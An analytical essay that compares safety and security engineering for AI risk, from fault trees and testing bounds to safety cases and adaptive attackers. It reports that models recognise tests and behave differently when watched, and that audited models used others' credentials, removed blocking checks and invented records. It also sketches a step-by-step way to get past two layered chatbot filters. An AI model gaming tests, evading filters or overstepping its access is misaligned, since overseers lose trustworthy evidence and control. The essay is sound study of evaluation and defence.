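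The tank's relief system needs SIL 3.

### A fault tree for the tank

A fault tree starts from the event that engineers want to prevent and works backwards through the smaller failures that could combine to cause it. An event tree runs forwards from a mishap, branching according to whether each safeguard works. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of both to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which estimated the probability of catastrophic reactor accidents.

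Suppose the tank has two relief valves, each with its own relay. A relay fails on one demand in 100, and so does a valve. Either failure disables that channel, so the chance of losing one channel is

1 − (0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 0.02.

The tank bursts only if both channels fail. If they fail independently, the probability is

0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004,

which meets the target of 0.0005. With one demand every ten years, the tank would burst about once in 25,000 years.

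But both relays may sit in the same damp cabinet, and the same fitter may service both valves. Suppose that 5% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both channels at once. (Reliability engineers call this share the beta factor.) The probability of losing both is now

(0.05 × 0.02) + (0.95 × 0.02)² ≈ 0.0014.

The relief system has dropped to SIL 2, and the tank bursts about once in 7,400 years. Adding a third identical channel with the same weakness would improve this only to about once in 10,000 years, whereas multiplying the three failure probabilities as if they were independent would give once in 1.25 million years. Moving one relay to a dry cabinet, or buying the second valve from a different maker, could help more than adding a third valve.

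The same mistake can occur in an event tree. Suppose workers are in the workshop a quarter of the time, but the pump usually malfunctions while they are filling the tank. Nearly every burst will then endanger them, rather than the quarter one might expect from the time they spend there.

### Worn parts and wrong programs

The fault tree so far leaves out the controller that commands both relays. Engineers can estimate how often its electronics will fail, because similar chips have failed before at measurable rates. They have no record of past failures for a newly written program.

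Khlaaf distinguishes random failures from systematic ones. Random failures, such as a relay contact corroding, can't be predicted individually, but a thousand similar relays will fail at a fairly steady average rate. Systematic failures come from mistakes that every copy shares. If a programmer typed 100 bar instead of 10, every copy of the program will keep the valve shut whenever dangerous pressure requires it to open, and replacing the controller with an identical one will not help. Only changing the design, or another cause of the mistake, removes a systematic failure.

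For this reason, standards for critical software specify how carefully engineers must develop it, and do not require them to measure its failure rate. Engineers assign the program a level according to the harm its failure could do. The higher the level, the more rigorously they must specify, review and test the program, an approach that Khlaaf calls "production excellence". In aviation the levels run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those with no effect on safety. Blanquart and colleagues describe a general consensus across industries that engineers should use probabilities for random hardware faults and development rigour for design faults. Engineers may assign a lower level to a component when an independent one can make up for its errors, but they must justify the claim of independence.

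The label "SIL 3 software" therefore combines a target probability of failure with a record of how people developed the software. Engineers rely on judgement to conclude that this work achieves the target, and the good safety record of aircraft software is some evidence that it does. But aircraft also have pilots and backup systems, so the record does not show how much of that safety comes from rigorous development.

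The probability of failure is harder to estimate for a trained model than for conventional software. Khlaaf points out that many techniques for building confidence in software, such as mathematically proving that a program meets its specification, do not transfer to machine learning, because a model's design does not determine what it learns.

### The limits of testing

Developers might instead test the finished program and count its failures. A programming mistake stays in the program until someone corrects it, but chance determines when an input will trigger it, so a program in a particular use can be said to have a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini took this view in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) and asked how much failure-free running it would take to justify claiming a very low rate.

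If a program fails at a constant rate of λ times per hour, the chance that it runs for *t* hours without failing is e^(−λ*t*). Suppose an observer begins with no idea what λ is and treats all values as equally plausible. After *t* failure-free hours, the chance that the program survives another *s* hours is

*t* ÷ (*t* + *s*).

When *s* equals *t*, this probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of getting through the next 1,000. Establishing an even chance of surviving a billion hours would require a billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. Greater confidence is justified only if the observer had good reason to trust the program before testing began.

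Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Testing many copies in parallel takes less time, but even 10,000 copies would need more than 11 years, and fixing a fault creates a new program that must be tested from the start. Butler and Finelli also considered having separate teams write several versions, so that the working versions could outvote one that fails. Multiplying the versions' failure rates to get a combined rate assumes that they fail independently, and confirming this would need as much testing as the original problem.

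Testing can support less strict targets. About 3,000 realistic demands without a failure are enough to support a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000 demands.

### Three million clean answers

Suppose a developer tests a chatbot on 3 million representative queries and finds no dangerous answers. If the true probability of a dangerous answer is *p*, the chance of a clean test is (1 − *p*)^3,000,000. The largest *p* that still gives a clean test at least 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound, and for *n* clean tests it is approximately

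*p* = 3 ÷ *n*.

Here it is about one in a million. At a billion queries a day, that rate would produce 1,000 dangerous answers a day.

The true rate may be far lower than one in a million, even zero. The test rules out only higher rates, in the sense that a chatbot with a higher rate would have passed less than 5% of the time. To bring the bound down to one dangerous answer a day, the developer would need 3 billion clean answers, or three days of traffic. Generating them may be affordable, but somebody also has to judge them. At ten seconds an answer, one person would need about four working years to judge 3 million answers and about 4,000 to judge 3 billion. A developer could use another model as the judge, but if it misses half the dangerous answers, the bound from 3 million clean answers doubles to two in a million.

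The bound also assumes that the test queries are independent draws from the queries that real users will send. There are several ways for this to go wrong:

- **Near-copies.** If testers produced the 3 million queries by rewording 3,000 originals, the evidence may be worth little more than 3,000 tests. The bound could then be as high as one in 1,000, or a million dangerous answers a day.
- **Missing users.** Suppose 1% of real queries are in a language that the testers left out, and the chatbot answers one in 1,000 of those dangerously. The overall rate is then one in 100,000, ten times the bound, although the test was clean.
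- **Longer sessions.** If an agent takes a harmful step once in a million steps, a session of 10,000 steps has about a 1% chance of containing one.

The bound also does not hold when an attacker searches for queries that cause failures, or when a model recognises a test and behaves better during it.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, trained to work persistently on long tasks, that failed during limited internal use in ways the tests before deployment had not captured. OpenAI paused access to it and concluded that tests are most useful when they match the distribution and length of sessions in real use. It then built new tests from the failures it had seen, and found that models that did better on them also behaved more safely in use. Because these tests deliberately over-represent known failures, a clean result on them cannot be used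 in the formula for the bound. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic raised a related concern in November 2026, arguing that single prompts and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

One response is to make a narrower claim. Khlaaf proposes borrowing an idea from self-driving cars, the "operational design domain", which describes the conditions in which a system is meant to work. Evidence that a car drives safely on a motorway in clear weather does not show that it can drive safely in a city. A developer who specified a chatbot's intended uses could draw test queries from them, and the bound on the probability of failure would apply to those uses. This works for a hospital's appointment assistant but much less well for a general chatbot sold for almost any purpose.

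### Putting numbers on advanced AI

Probabilistic risk assessment uses fault trees, event trees and similar methods to estimate risk. It assumes that engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail, but this is difficult when people use an AI model for tasks its developer never considered.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Wisakanto and colleagues, adapts the method to AI systems. Assessors work through a catalogue of a system's capabilities, its knowledge, its means of acting and the parts of the world it could affect. For each entry, they ask how harm might come from the system being good at something or bad at it. They trace paths forwards from the system to possible harms, and backwards from each harm to the features of the system that would make it possible. The catalogue is meant to keep assessors from looking only at widely discussed dangers.

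The resulting report card puts risks into bands and states the assumptions behind them. Assessors choose the bands using written scales, so others can check their reasoning. A band is still not a measured frequency like the relay's one failure in 100 demands.

Murray and colleagues proposed a more numerical method in 2025. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, the analyst picks a scenario, such as criminals using AI to break into companies, and splits it into three parts: how often attacks begin, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. Historical data supply starting figures for the case without AI, and experts judge how far a model's scores on standard tests should raise each one. A computer repeatedly draws random values from the experts' ranges to produce a range for the expected annual damage.

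The test scores are measured, but experts use their judgement to estimate an attacker's chance of success from a score. The researchers have also tried using language models to simulate experts. Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 specialists, warn that experts struggle to give informed judgements without data to calibrate on. The historical baseline is also getting harder to establish, because records of cyberattacks seldom show whether the attackers used AI, and attacks without it will become hard to find.

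According to Jackson and colleagues, most current models assume that their parameters are independent, an assumption that is "rarely justified". If an attack has five independent steps, each of which succeeds half the time, the whole attack succeeds with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%. But if half the attackers are skilled and succeed at each step with probability 0.9, while the rest succeed with probability 0.1, the whole attack succeeds about 30% of the time. The average for each step is still one half, but the attacker's skill is a common cause that makes the steps tend to succeed together.

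A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables in which the probability of each depends on those that feed into it. Jackson and colleagues have proposed using one to decide when the risk from a model crosses a threshold that should trigger an audit or a pause. Such a network can require many probabilities. A yes-or-no variable that depends on ten other yes-or-no variables needs 1,024, one for each combination of their values, and for AI few of these come from data.

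Building these models can help even when the final estimate is poor. An analyst who has to write down each step may discover that one of them is a bottleneck, or that two supposedly separate safeguards depend on the same software. But a regulator who sees a precise figure for annual damage may overlook how much of it came from opinion.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. For the tank, the main claim might be that the controller is safe in this workshop with this gas. Supporting claims would cover the valves, the program and the workers' training, each backed by evidence such as inspection records. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), which re-examines how developers apply safety cases to AI, traces their formal introduction to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety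 cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of the most advanced models should write them too, either voluntarily or because governments require it.

Jackson and colleagues note that a safety case is not meant to produce a probability or to cover every risk. It can include a probability as evidence, as well as evidence that nobody knows how to quantify, such as an explanation of why a model has no access to the valves. Its weakness is that a well-organised argument may be persuasive even when a premise is wrong.

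After the July break-in and further incidents, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* in September 2026. The paper calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training adjusts its weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely.) OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

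The guidelines cover the model's alignment, containment and monitoring, but not its use after training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested and set thresholds that block further work. An unanswered urgent alert should automatically pause the run.

Much of the rest concerns who makes the judgement. According to Bu (卜), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another member of staff must look for flaws in the safety case, independently assess the risk, and write a dissent, which the training team must answer. The senior reviewers, who include the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. These rules make it harder for one optimistic team to approve its own work, but they do not set a tolerable probability of harm or a method for calculating the probability.

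Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI as thezvi, considers the guidelines a great improvement on current practice. But in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* he doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, and he worries about their reliance on lists of risks. He also wants attempted misbehaviour to count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. This would help with estimation, since attempts are more common than successes and would give investigators more data.

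OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) announced that safety cases had become part of the company's process. It described four layers of protection, designed so that if one fails, others can limit the harm. Like the tank's two relief channels, the layers protect much less if one cause, such as a sufficiently skilled model, can defeat them all. OpenAI writes that it evaluates whether the combined protections are sufficient at each stage, which calls for an estimate of how often a single cause would defeat every layer.

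Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI has also brought in outside assessors to complement its safety cases. Apollo Research will examine whether models could work covertly against their developers. Two of the claims it will assess are that models have not attempted this during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. The strength of the first claim depends on the second. If 300,000 representative sessions show no attempt and monitoring catches every attempt, the upper bound on the rate of attempts is one in 100,000 sessions. If monitoring catches only one attempt in 100, the upper bound rises to one in 1,000.

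## Assessing an attacker who adapts

The estimates for the tank's relief valves and for the chatbot's 3 million clean answers describe failures that happen by chance. Attackers choose when and where to act, so a failure that would happen by chance once in a million prompts may happen every time an attacker tries.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

A common way to extend the safety engineers' arithmetic to attacks is the formula

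risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence.

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds if attempted, and consequence is the harm a successful attack does. The US Department of Homeland Security began using estimates of all three after the attacks of 11 September 2001. National laboratories had proposed these estimates, drawing on methods for studying reactor accidents, according to *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011).

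Suppose an analyst has to protect two sites. A successful attack would do 100 units of harm at site A and 80 at site B. An attack on either succeeds half the time, and past attacks suggest that 70% of future ones will hit A and 30% will hit B. For one attack, the formula gives

(0.7 × 0.5 × 100) + (0.3 × 0.5 × 80) = 35 + 12 = 47.

The analyst spends the whole budget on A and cuts its vulnerability to 0.1. The formula's total falls to 7 + 12 = 19, so the budget seems to have removed three-fifths of the risk. But an attacker who notices the new defences will go to B, where an attack still does 0.5 × 80 = 40 units of harm on average. Before the spending, he would have chosen A, where an attack did 50 units on average, so the budget has lowered the average harm by only 10 units.

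If the analyst can also divide the budget, and lowering vulnerability by a given amount costs the same at either site, the best division against this attacker makes the two sites equally attractive targets.

| Defence | Vulnerability of A | Vulnerability of B | Risk by the formula | Harm if the attacker picks the worse site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 47 | 50 |
| Whole budget on A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 19 | 40 |
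| Budget divided | 0.27 | 0.33 | 26.7 | 26.7 |

Under the formula, the whole budget goes to A, which is the right choice if attackers keep targeting A and B in the old proportions. Splitting the budget is better if the chance that the attacker adapts is above about 37%. The analyst therefore needs to know how attackers respond to defences, which the formula does not include.

In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, Cox (2008) criticises the formula for ignoring correlations among its three terms, such as when attackers prefer weakly defended sites. The risks it gives for separate targets cannot simply be added together, and scoring each target does not show how best to spend a budget. The three numbers are also subjective and ambiguous. Cox instead recommends two-level optimisation, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible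 defence, then picks the defence that does best against the response to it. The last row of the table uses this procedure.

### What the attacker knows

Brown and Cox argue that the analyst's own estimate can change the risk. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who learns the ranking might avoid the top two, expecting strong defences, and the bottom two, expecting them to fail. He then carries out the third, and the attacks the experts thought most likely never happen. Another attacker, unsure of his own chances, might copy whichever attack the experts consider most likely to succeed, which would make even a random ranking appear accurate.

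Keeping the estimate secret does not solve the problem, because the attacker can do his own research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, attack A has a 30% chance of succeeding and attack B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths from one attack to 100,000, or from both to 200,000 each. Since B looks better for the attacker, a defender following the simple analysis would defend only against B.

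But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. With probability 0.6 he learns that it would, and carries it out. Otherwise he turns to A, which succeeds 30% of the time. The expected number of lives saved is then

- 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 if the defender protects only against B;
- (0.6 × 800,000) + (0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000) = 576,000 if the defender protects partly against both.

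Brown and Cox also suggest that better-informed attackers can be less of a threat, since they drop plans they know would fail. In their example, the chance of any attack falls from 1 to 0.72 if the attacker can research both options. But every attack he makes then succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack is also 0.72. That is no lower than when he can research only B, and higher than the 0.6 chance with no research.

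Records of past attacks can mislead in the same way. Brown and Cox describe a hypothetical history in which some attackers are elite and others ordinary, and the defender cannot tell them apart.

| Successful attacks | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| All attackers, as the defender sees them | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

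The defender sees that type A attacks succeed four times as often as type B and strengthens the defences against them. That pushes attackers towards type B, which works nearly twice as well as type A for both groups of attackers. Type A looked more dangerous only because the elite attackers had been using it.

Brown and Cox were answering a 2010 paper by Ezell and colleagues, who regarded expected consequences as a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. Ezell replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not show the critics' methods would work at full scale. *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011) responded that analysts cannot allow for knowledge they lack, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim.

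They are right about the logic, but their counterexamples do not show how often relying on the formula leads to bad decisions in practice. By their own account, it leads to good decisions when the attacker's research cannot change his choice. For example, if research could change B's chance of success only to 0.4 or 0.8, and A's only to 0.25 or 0.35, he would choose B whatever he learned.

### Average loss and worst loss

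Qi and colleagues describe the same two ways of judging a defence in machine learning, by the average loss and by the largest loss. Minimising the largest loss is called minimax.

Developers usually aim for a low average loss when they make chatbots refuse dangerous requests. They collect many forbidden requests and train the model to be less likely to answer them, which lowers the average loss over that fixed collection. Adversarial training is a minimax method. At each step, an algorithm looks for the small change *δ* to an input *x* that raises the loss *L* most, and training then adjusts the model's settings *θ* on the altered input. The goal is to find the *θ* that minimises

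E[max *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*)],

where the maximum covers every change the developer allows the attacker, and the average covers the ordinary inputs he starts from. As with the two sites, the defender moves first and the attacker responds.

Safety and security engineers also judge test results differently. According to Qi and colleagues, security researchers largely lose faith in a defence once a single attack designed to get around it succeeds. A safety engineer might be very pleased with one failure in a million trials.

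Suppose a chatbot has two layers of safeguards, one filter on requests and another on answers, and each misses one dangerous case in a thousand. If the misses are independent, about one dangerous exchange in a million gets past both filters.

An attacker can work on the filters one at a time. He rewords his request until the first filter lets it through, which takes about 1,000 attempts. Keeping that wording, he asks for the answer in different forms, such as a poem or a table, until one gets past the second filter, which takes about 1,000 more. The total is about 2,000 attempts instead of a million, and the method may then work every time, for him and anyone he tells.

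This shortcut works only if the attacker knows which filter stopped him. If the system refuses in the same words whichever filter blocks a request, he has to get past both at once, which could take the full million attempts. The developer can also limit the number of attempts. If the system suspends an account after 20 blocked requests, 2,000 attempts would use up about 100 accounts, and a million about 50,000. The number of attempts an attack needs is often more useful to a defender than the rate at which each filter fails.

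### Describing the attacker

Security practitioners often specify the attackers a system must withstand instead of estimating the probability of an attack. This specification, called a design basis threat, describes the attackers' numbers, tools and knowledge. The tank's owner might specify two intruders with bolt cutters and a laptop who know the plant's layout and have help from one employee. Engineers then assess whether these people could burst the tank. If they could, the defences are inadequate, however rare such people are.

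Choosing which attacker to plan for still requires a judgement about likelihood. Somebody decided that two intruders were plausible and twenty were not, and the analysis does not cover an attack by three. A design basis threat does not always replace the threat formula. America's water industry borrowed the method from the nuclear industry, but its risk models are still based on multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence, according to *Empirical Risk Analysis Methodology for Adversarial Threats against Critical Infrastructure*.

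Aviation combines the two approaches. As Blanquart and colleagues describe it, engineers rate the likelihood of each threat on a five-point scale from frequent to extremely improbable. They then give each protective function a security level from E to A according to how many steps it must lower that likelihood. A function that must take a threat from frequent to extremely remote lowers it three steps, so it is level B. A safety level depends mainly on the severity of the harm, but a security level also depends on the attackers' skill, means and motives, and on what they have learned about the system. A security level that was adequate when the aircraft entered service may therefore become inadequate even if nobody changes the aircraft.

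The American research organisation RAND (2024) studied the theft of model weights by defining five tiers of attacker according to their resources and abilities. It interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of leading AI companies. The study covers 38 distinct methods of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-authored the study. The experts estimated how feasible each method would be for each tier.

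RAND also defined five security levels for developers. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes level 1 as protection against amateurs, level 3 as protection against crime syndicates or insiders, and level 5 as protection against a state's hackers when the developer is their priority target. The study's feasibility scores are rough averages of expert opinion, not measured success rates, but they can help a security team decide which attacks to prepare for first. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attack methods, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong.

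RAND later extended the levels to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. These are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

In March 2026 a non-profit task force published a first draft of requirements for level 5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker as an operation comparable to 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029.

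Several of the draft's measures work without any estimate of how likely an attack is. The weights stay on machines with no connection to outside networks. A physical limit on the outgoing data rate is meant to prevent theft even if everything else fails, whether the attacker is a spy, a hacker or the model itself. If the weights take up one terabyte and the connection carries one megabit a second, copying them out would take about 93 days.

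### Effort as a measure

Developers also hire or build their own attackers, called red teams, to try to break a system before real attackers do. A red team's most useful result is often how much effort it needed. If a team searches for 500 hours and finds nothing, that is evidence that attackers with similar time and no more skill would also fail.

Littlewood and Strigini's formula for failure-free running time gives a rough idea of how weak this evidence is against larger groups. Suppose the red team and the attackers are equally skilled, search at a steady rate, and nobody knew beforehand how hard the system would be to break. After 500 hours without success, the chance that the system survives another 50,000 hours of attack is

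500 ÷ (500 + 50,000) ≈ 1%.

A few dozen criminals working for a year could easily break a system that resisted one tester for three months. Criminals with better tools would need less time.

OpenAI now gives AI agents large amounts of computing power to look for misbehaviour in its models. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that these agents found models that had used other people's credentials to finish tasks, removed checks that blocked their progress and invented records without telling the user. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2026 that the results depend on the agents' access and resources and do not show how often such behaviour occurs in real use.

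Expert-based models of AI misuse are meant to supply the missing frequencies. The method that Murray and colleagues proposed in 2025 has the same three parts as the threat formula, so the same criticism applies if its attack frequencies come from before criminals had the AI system in question. Suppose 900 attacks a year use deceptive emails and succeed 5% of the time, while 100 exploit software flaws and succeed 4% of the time. That makes 45 + 4 = 49 successful attacks. If experts judge that a new model raises the success rate for software flaws to 20%, and the analyst keeps the old mix of attacks, the estimate rises to 65. If all the attackers switch to software flaws, 200 of the 1,000 attacks succeed at that rate.

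Brown and Cox cite research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which experts' forecasts of political events were slightly worse than random guesses. Estimating how well a familiar technique works is easier than forecasting a war, so experts may be better at judging the separate steps of an attack than at predicting which attack someone will choose.

### When the system under test may be the adversary

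Unlike a relay, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better during the test. This evaluation awareness weakens any upper bound on its failure rate that a developer infers from tests with no failures.

Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and recognises a share *s* of *n* tests. Only the other tests provide evidence about its behaviour in use, so the 95% upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers rises from 3 ÷ *n* to

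3 ÷ ((1 − *s*) × *n*).

With 3 million clean tests, the bound rises from one in a million to about six in a million if the model recognises 84% of the tests (*s* = 0.84). At *s* = 0.999 it is one in 1,000, and if the model recognises every test, there is no bound. These bounds are optimistic if the model recognises tests of dangerous behaviour more easily than other tests.

Models can already tell tests from real use fairly well when asked. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 746 records of conversations and agents' work to 12 models and asked whether each record came from a test or from real use. They scored each model by the chance that it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real record, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and newer models did better than older ones from the same company.

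The scores depend on the method used. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76 here, but The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports a score of 0.83 in an earlier study that used a different collection of 1,000 records. Li and colleagues also found that about 11% of the variation in how test-like the models judged real records depended on which model had produced the records. The scores measure whether a model can spot a test when asked, and it may not consider the question otherwise.

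Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can sometimes see a model considering whether it is being tested. In a November 2026 OpenAI study reported by Infobae, six models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of comparable cases from real use.

Reading a model's reasoning may miss many cases where it recognizes a test, though. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) trained simple detectors on the internal activity of six open-weight models. The best detector for each model separated test prompts from ordinary chats better than chance, with scores above 0.7. But the models said or hinted that they were being tested in only 0.17% to 6.10% of their answers, and the detectors barely predicted which answers those would be. The detectors may have partly picked up the style of the prompts,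 since exam questions are usually written differently from chats.

It is harder to tell whether recognising a test changes what a model does. In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported on training meant to stop models from acting covertly against their instructions. The training cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model in tests from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's reasoning often mentioned the test, and covert actions became rarer as the model's awareness of being tested increased, so the researchers could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement.

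Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes a similar finding from Anthropic in the same month. The model showed that it had noticed a test about 13% of the time. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition, misaligned behaviour increased in some cases, although the model remained at least as well aligned as its predecessors. Anthropic doubted that the model was trying to fool anyone and thought that recognising a test might make its ethical principles more salient. Whatever the motive, the test result may be a less reliable guide to how the model behaves when it doesn't recognise a test.

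The OpenAI study of November 2026 found the opposite effect. All six models tested heeded warnings less often in the test than in comparable real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Success depended on the purpose that a model attributed to the test. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts in which they correctly identified it as a test of heeding warnings, but in 22.8% of those in which they took it for a test of resisting malicious instructions, presumably because the warning then looked like a trick to ignore. The study covered only six models and matched tests to real cases only approximately, but the result makes correction harder. Because this test made the models look worse than they were, a developer can't assume that tests always make a model look better and lower its score to compensate.

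Telling models that they are being watched also changes their answers. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment in which ten models faced everyday dilemmas with a rule to follow. They followed the rule about 5 to 50 percentage points more often, depending on the model, when told that their answers might be monitored than when told that they would not be. The tank's owner would expect a similar effect from telling workers that they will be inspected.

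Developers have responded by making tests more realistic. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic now bases some scenarios on real internal records. OpenAI has found that models can recognize even simulations built from real conversations if a simulated tool returns inconsistent answers, and that a test which seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to judge one advanced model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

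### Using both kinds of estimate

The tank's owner needs to know both how often the relief system fails by accident and the worst an attacker could do to it. By the earlier estimate, accidental causes disable both relief channels on about 14 demands in 10,000. An intruder who can rewrite the pressure limit in the shared controller disables both every time. A third channel on the same controller would make accidental failures a little rarer but would not stop the intruder.

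Engineers can include accidental and deliberate causes of failure in one analysis. *Security and Safety Modelling in Embedded Systems* (Mazzini, Favaro and colleagues, 2014) describes a European project whose tools list security breaches alongside ordinary malfunctions, so that engineers trace the effects of both in the same way. Multiplying the result by an invented probability of attack would bring back the problems of the threat formula. It is better to leave that probability out and report separately how often the tank bursts by accident and which attackers could burst it.

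Planning only for the worst case sets no limit on spending, because there is always a stronger attacker to imagine, and a bakery does not need to withstand a billion-dollar operation. Past frequencies are also a tolerably good guide to some attackers. Burglars adapt, but insurers can still set premiums from past claims because there are many burglars and their habits as a group change slowly. The same may be true of common frauds committed with chatbots, but is much less likely to be true of a single state trying to steal a model's weights.

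The case for combining methods is strongest when the system itself may be the adversary, because each kind of evidence has a different weakness. OpenAI argues that fixed tests, monitoring in real use and adversarial audits are more convincing together than any one alone. Fixed tests let a developer compare one model with the next, but models may recognise them. Audits can find failures that nobody thought to test for, but they don't measure how often those failures occur. If an audit finds a model using somebody else's credentials, investigators can search the records of real use for the same behaviour and count how often it occurred there. That count will be too low if the model also recognises when it is being monitored, which Business Standard reports that Anthropic considers possible.

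## How safety engineers and security practitioners work

Combining the two kinds of estimate takes people from both professions, who are trained to react differently to the same event. Suppose a technician arrives in the morning and finds one of the tank's relief valves clamped shut. A safety engineer would want to alert every plant with the same valve that day. A security practitioner would copy the access logs, find out who was on the site overnight and tell as few people as possible, because whoever clamped the valve may still work there.

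| | Safety engineers | Security practitioners |
|---|---|---|
| Usual evidence | Failure records, hazard analyses, proof of careful development | Attempts to break in, and the effort they took |
| Who may see a report | Anyone who runs similar equipment | People who need it, at least until a repair is ready |
| After a failure | Encourage witnesses to talk, find the causes, publish them | Shut the intruder out, preserve the evidence, call the police |
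| After a repair | Reassess the system before using it again | Install the repair before attackers use the flaw |
| One counterexample | Adds one failure to the record, unless it exposes a design mistake | Can discredit a whole defence |

In *Safety Practice and its Practitioners*, Gleirscher and Nyokabi (2018) surveyed 124 people who work on safety-critical systems and found that safety decisions depended mainly on expert opinion and the memory of earlier projects.

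Safety engineers also care about a single failure if it comes from the design, as the mistyped pressure limit did. Jailbreaks are similar, because every copy of a model shares the weakness, and some jailbreaks work on models from several companies. A developer who counts a jailbreak as one bad answer in a million is treating a design fault as a random failure, such as a part wearing out.

### Certificates and patches

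A safety certificate covers a particular version of a system. Khlaaf gives the example of aviation, where authorities approve a specific aircraft design. An engineer who changes a certified program has to work out which safety evidence the change undermines, a job called change impact analysis. Gleirscher and Nyokabi cite 14 interviews in which safety practitioners said that the amount of information overwhelmed them and that they struggled to trust earlier analyses.

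Security practitioners want repairs installed quickly, because attackers can study a published repair to find the flaw it fixes. Suppose the tank's owner needs 120 days to reassess a repaired controller, and the researcher who found the flaw publishes the details after 90 days. Anyone can then read how to attack the controller for 30 days before its owner is allowed to install the repair.

AI developers mostly work like security practitioners and change their models often. Any change to the weights could invalidate old test results, and nobody has a reliable change impact analysis for trained models that would show which results still hold.

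### Safety culture

The term "safety culture" came into wide use through the inquiry into the 1986 Chernobyl reactor explosion. An advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency used it to describe what the plant and its overseers had lacked. In 1991 the group defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that make nuclear safety an overriding priority.

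The group's first report had put most of the blame on the operators. In 1992 the group gave more weight to the reactor's design, because inserting the control rods could briefly raise the reactor's power. Staff at the Ignalina plant, which had the same type of reactor, had seen this effect in 1983, but nobody had added a warning to the Chernobyl operators' instructions. The first report's focus on the operators had hidden this fault, which every reactor of that type shared.

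Aviation has a system for sharing warnings about near misses. In 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly escaped the same mistake and told their company, but the warning didn't reach other airlines. In 1976 the United States set up a confidential reporting system run by NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA removes names from the reports, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for a pilot who reports an unintended violation within ten days.

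These protections do not cover crimes, and the waiver does not cover deliberate violations. Safety specialists call this a "just culture", in which people can admit honest mistakes without punishment but still answer for reckless or malicious acts. The reporting system therefore uses intent to decide whom to protect.

### Security culture

Security practitioners traditionally share information on a need-to-know basis. This limits what a spy or a disloyal employee can learn, but workers who never hear of a break-in may not recognise the next one. The same tension affects research, where safety specialists aim for openness and security specialists may have to keep their results confidential.

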